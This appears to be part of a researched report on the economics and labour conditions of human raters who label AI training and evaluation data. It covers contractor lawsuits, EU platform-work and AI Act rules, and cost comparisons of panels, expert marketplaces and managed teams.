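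About 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Another 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, 11% had paid time to recover, and 1% had a limit on hours spent with sensitive content. Unions have published protocols for safer moderation, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that no major technology company has adopted these or similar recommendations.

One respondent suggested moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year. But a developer would want to keep experienced raters on difficult safety labels. The developer could lose less of their experience by staggering the moves, so that experienced raters can train their replacements.

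### Are raters employees in the United States?

Independent contractors in the United States have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or workers' compensation insurance. The federal law that protects employees who discuss their pay does not cover them either. AWU-CWA and TechEquity give the share of contractors in their sample as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that vendors wrongly classify raters as contractors. Futurism, citing *New York Magazine*, reports three such class actions against Mercor in the seven months before April 2026, excluding suits over its data breach. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about contractor status, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm. Bianet also reports that Surge AI faces a similar case over contractor status and wages. Settlements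 usually leave the legal question open, so Scale AI's settlement wouldn't establish whether raters on other platforms are employees.

Even when raters are clearly employees, it can be hard to establish who employs them. In January 2025, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, which would have obliged it to bargain with them. Fraizer reports that a court nullified the decision in April. GlobalLogic's raters would therefore probably have to negotiate with GlobalLogic alone, and Google could respond to an agreement by cancelling the contract.

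Employee status alone wouldn't solve the problems with labels. About 81% of survey respondents were employees, but most respondents found their performance standards unclear.

### The European directive on platform work

The European Union has gone further with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law presumes a person is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. The platform must then prove otherwise, and a contract that calls the person self-employed is weak evidence.

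This could matter a great deal for managed teams of freelancers. Compulsory training, close supervision and strict time limits may all count as signs of control, although the test depends on national law. A marketplace that only lists tasks faces less legal risk. A platform that wanted to avoid employing its raters might therefore train and supervise them less, which would probably make their labels worse. It could instead employ them and get the benefits of a stable team.

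The directive also gives workers rights over automated management. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* lists the rights to information about the systems that platforms use, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest those decisions. A rater suspended by an algorithm for poor accuracy could ask a person to review the suspension. The vendor would then need to keep the disputed labels and the rubric behind them. An outsider would need the same records to trace a label.

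For now, few raters can rely on these rights. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until governments write it into national law. For contracts that already existed on December 2, the presumption doesn't cover work done before that date.

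The directive applies only to work done in the EU, so it does not cover raters in Kenya or elsewhere in the Global South. A disproportionate share of data workers live there, according to the German development agency GIZ (2026).

### The AI Act's rules on data

The EU's AI Act regulates labelling, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 10 requires the companies that build these systems to manage how they prepare training and test data, including annotation and labelling, and to examine the data for bias. The companies must also describe the labelling procedures in their technical documentation.

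These duties don't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it, so many preference and safety labels will fall outside Article 10. Where Article 10 does apply, the company must show its documentation to regulators on request but doesn't have to publish it. The Act requires the company to describe its labelling procedure, but not to record who made each label or which version of the rubric they used, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain why a particular answer was marked safe.

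## What do reliable labels cost at scale?

Cheap labels can end up expensive if the buyer has to discard many of them, so a fair comparison uses the price of a usable label, which includes discarded work, recruitment, training, review and idle time. With plausible prices, a vetted panel is the cheapest way to compare two models if one is clearly better. A managed team can cost less if the models are close in quality or the developer runs many evaluations.

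### The price of a usable label

For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, any one of several possible people, or one particular person. Forty-one raters came from Prolific and had reported skills in "English language", and another seven were university students who had done well in linguistics classes.

The Prolific raters cost $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann kept the work of only 18 of them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The students cost $68.75 per 100, so Hartmann considered them the cheaper source of usable labels.

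However, Hartmann applied the filter only to the Prolific side of this price comparison. The students' price counts all their labels, although the same filter kept only two of the seven students. The filter removed raters who scored below chance on the few items that required reading the surrounding thread, then kept the more accurate half of the rest, so some of the 23 excluded Prolific raters may have done acceptable work.

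| | Prolific raters | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Cost of 100 labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Cost of 100 correct labels, without filtering | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Raters who passed the filter | 18 of 41 | 2 of 7 |
| Cost of 100 labels that passed the filter | $93.33 | About $241 |

The last figure for the students is 68.75 × 7/2, and with only seven people it could easily have been very different. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. The study shows how much discarded work can add to a price, but not that the students were better value. Nobody supervised either group, so the study also can't show what a managed team costs.

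Self-reported expertise didn't improve accuracy here. Another group of Prolific raters, who claimed no skill in the subject, were right 69.0% of the time.

For a managed team, the calculation has more parts:

cost per usable label = (setup + labels bought × (pay + fees + review + idle time)) / labels kept

Setup covers recruiting raters, training them and writing the rubric. A team on hourly pay also costs money while it waits for the next model, whereas workers on a crowd platform aren't paid for waiting. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe raters at vendors who also wait for work and do unpaid training, so a vendor's price may be low partly because its raters aren't paid for some of their time.

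### What raters earn

Most current pay figures come from companies that recruit raters. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected several in September 2026, and Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* adds others, some of them from American newspapers.

| Work | Pay per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted panel (Prolific) | £15, about $20 | What Hartmann paid, described as very high for Prolific |
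| Simple rating tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's compilation of data from job sites |
| Average for AI trainers | $31 | The same compilation |
| Some general tasks at Mercor | About $50 | Al Bayan |
| Average at Mercor | $105–125 | Mercor and its chief executive |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Consultants and bankers at Surge AI | $300–500 | Surge AI's advertisements |

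Raters can earn far less than the advertised rate. According to Dagens PS, one company promised Swedish-speaking raters at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3. Rates also differ between platforms. On December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public listings.

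Pay also varies with location and language. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Scale AI's Outlier platform advertised up to $180 an hour for an American doctor, $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania and $7.50 for Tagalog work in the Philippines. Part of the gap presumably reflects the doctor's medical knowledge, though Cook calls this the same work.

The developer pays more than the rater receives. Sacra estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, a developer would pay about $160 to $185 an hour for an expert who earns $111.

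Workforce figures need similar care. Mercor claims more than five million experts, but The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that is only about eight hours of work a week each. The 30,000 figure is more useful to a buyer who needs work done this month. On Prolific, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

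### Starting, growing and changing course

Marketplaces can grow quickly. Sacra reports that single projects at Mercor can reach more than 5,000 contractors. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a contractor called Katya said that one Mercor offer scheduled the introductory video call for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. Her previous project had stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Developers can buy this flexibility, but contractors who start at 45 minutes' notice have little time to learn a rubric.

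A shortage of people with rare skills limits how far labelling can grow, whether on a crowd platform or with a managed team. Mercor's chief executive told *Fast Company* that demand for experts was three to four times what the company could supply, though he has an interest in making experts sound scarce. Hartmann looked on Prolific for young women who were native English speakers and had studied linguistics, but found too few to require a linguistics degree.

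The table gives the likely strengths of each arrangement:

| | Vetted panel | Expert marketplace | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fast, if the form is ready | Fast for common professions | Slow, because of hiring and training |
| Grow | Fast until the filters exhaust the pool | Fast, but supervision may not keep up | Slow, since each new rater needs training |
| Change the rubric | Easy to publish, hard to teach | Depends on how the project records changes | Easy to explain and check |
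| Add a language | Depends on who has joined | Often possible through recruitment | Needs new raters and a reviewer who knows the language |

### More items or more raters per item?

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one label for each of 1,000 items, or labels from 100 raters for each of ten items. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to measure.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested this with a simulation based on real data sets. It works roughly as follows:

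1. For each invented item, the program draws the probability of each label from a pattern like that in the real data.
2. It uses those probabilities to generate human labels and the verdicts of model A. Model B's verdicts come from the same probabilities mixed with noise, so A is better by design.
3. It scores both models against the human labels.
4. It repeats this 1,000 times and checks how easily a gap that large could arise if the models were equally good.

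The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500. They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy is how often a model's most common verdict matches the majority label. Total variation compares the full spread of the model's verdicts with that of the raters. If 30% of raters call an answer harmful and the model does so 50% of the time, the difference is 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.2 for "not harmful", or 0.4 in total.

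The table shows the smallest budget they tried that reliably detected the better model when B's noise was set at 30%.

| Data set | Accuracy: labels (raters per item) | Total variation: labels (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| D3code (offensive language, 21 countries) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

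Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that three to five raters per item are often too few. That is right for measuring the range of opinion, but for majority labels in these three data sets, using one or two raters per item and more items gave the best results. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, with a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

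The figures for total variation are seriously limited because, with 80 raters per item, 500 labels cover only about six conversations. Six may be enough in a simulation where every item comes from the same simple pattern, but they can't cover medical advice, jokes, coding and everything else people ask a chatbot. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their results on newly collected data. The results also apply less directly to comparisons of two chatbot answers, because their models assign labels, as a safety classifier does.

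Raters' habits can increase the number of raters needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that when a simulation tracked each rater across items, the best number of raters per item for DICES rose from 40 to 100 on one measure. A rater who is strict about one conversation tends to be strict about the next, so many labels from the same people contain less information than their number suggests. A team of 12 can't provide 100 people's opinions on an item, so a developer who wants to measure the spread of opinion needs a panel.

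### Sending only the hard items to people

Another way to save money is to have a language model or a cheap crowd label the easy items and trained raters label the rest. Suppose a developer has 10,000 items, a model label costs two cents and a label from a managed team costs $5. Having the team label everything would cost $50,000. If the model labels everything and the team relabels the hardest 2,000 items, the total is $10,200. Having the team audit 500 of the remaining items would add $2,500.

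The difficulty is identifying the hard items. Miranda and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in *Hybrid Preferences*, using the MultiPref comparisons, which had both human and model labels:

1. They made many versions of the data, each with a different mix of human and model labels.
2. They trained a reward model on each version and measured its performance on a benchmark.
3. They used the results to train a simpler model that predicted this performance from the kinds of items people had labelled, such as requests with a safety concern.
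4. For new data, they generated many ways to divide the items between people and a language model, and chose the one with the best predicted result.

The chosen mixes of human and model labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. The method also worked in simulations on three other data sets. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised a moderate safety concern, perhaps because models already handle obvious cases and people also struggle with the most complex ones.

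A buyer first has to pay for both kinds of label on a large sample, so the method saves money only if the results carry over to later data. The method also selects items for their effect on a benchmark, which may not match what the developer cares about.

In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the data, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They use its scores to find groups of labels that are probably wrong, have people correct them, and repeat. They report matching the quality of fully human labels with much less human work. But the reward model may also learn the language model's systematic mistakes and score them as correct, so it is worth having people check some of the items that look safe to skip.

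A simpler system sends an item to a person when the model's confidence is low. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahmed and others in which this method let models replace 9–33% of manual labelling in software engineering without significantly changing inter-rater agreement.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that AI judges with different prompts or names may behave almost like copies of one another. If they do, their agreement is a poor substitute for confidence, because it is only weak evidence of whether an item is easy.

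### What AI judges and users can replace

AI judges already produce many safety labels, and they can outperform ordinary raters on some difficult tasks. In Hartmann's study, the best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the 48 Prolific raters and students. Only one person, a student, did better than the model, with 95.7%.

Human raters were still useful because they noticed a flaw in the rubric. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many raters marked them as generic, apparently because such statements apply to any person. Hartmann counted these answers as errors but later revised the categories. The models tended to follow the instructions as written, so a developer that used only AI judges might have applied the faulty rule to every item without learning of the problem.

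Models may also need help with unusual cases and long contexts. Kimi K3 did worse when "they" meant one particular person than when it was plural. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged 94% of comments correctly when it didn't open the thread and 84% when it did. Reading the thread may have made the model less accurate, or the model may have opened threads mainly for harder comments.

Labels that score well on a test don't necessarily make good training data. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models trained on AI-generated labels consistently did worse than models trained on human ones. So people still need to check the rubric, the rare cases and a random sample of the labels that the model marks as easy. A model's predictions of what a group of people finds offensive can't be relied on until someone has checked them with that group.

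Users can supply preference labels for free. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest filtering out careless clicks by taking the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random. This might work for training data, but it is circular for evaluation, because the developer must know which model is better before filtering the votes.

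### A budget for comparing two models

The following budget combines the pay figures with the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two models. It assumes that:

- each comparison takes five minutes
- raters earn $20 an hour on the panel, $31 in the managed team and $111 in the expert marketplace, and receive 65% of what the developer pays
- the developer discards a fifth of the panel's labels
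- review and idle time add a quarter to the team's price
- raters recognise the better answer 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively, and their mistakes don't favour either model

Setting up the panel costs $500, which pays for a qualification test. Setting up the team costs $8,600, which pays for eight hours of training for 12 raters and 40 hours of a supervisor's time at $100 an hour. Setting up the marketplace costs $3,400, which pays for a two-hour introduction to the rubric for ten experts. The accuracy, setup and overhead figures are guesses, so a developer should replace them with its own.

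| | Vetted panel | Managed team | Expert marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per usable comparison | $3.20 | $5.00 | $14.20 |
| Comparisons needed if A is better in 60% | 1,225 | 544 | 306 |
| Total cost, including setup | $4,400 | $11,300 | $7,700 |
| Comparisons needed if A is better in 52% | 30,625 | 13,611 | 7,656 |
| Total cost, including setup | $98,500 | $76,700 | $112,100 |

The panel is cheapest if A has a large lead, because training the team costs more than the whole panel study. The team is cheapest if the lead is small. Even with a large lead, the team would become cheaper than the panel by the seventh evaluation if the same raters stayed and needed no retraining.

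Leaving setup aside, better raters are worth their price up to this ratio:

maximum price ratio = ((2 × better raters' accuracy − 1) / (2 × cheaper raters' accuracy − 1))²

If the team's raters are right 80% of the time and the panel's 70%, the team can save money as long as it costs less than 2.25 times as much as the panel per usable comparison. It costs 1.56 times as much, so it can recover its setup cost. If training raised the team's accuracy only to 75%, the limit would also be 1.56, and the team would never save money.

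The experts would be worth up to four times the panel's price, but here they cost about 4.4 times as much. They would be much better value for specialised questions. If the panel were right on only 60% of medical answers and the experts were still right on 90%, the experts would be worth up to 16 times the panel's price.

The formula doesn't apply if a group's mistakes favour one model, for instance because its members prefer longer answers. The developer would then have to find raters who check the facts, or change the task so that the panel checks them.
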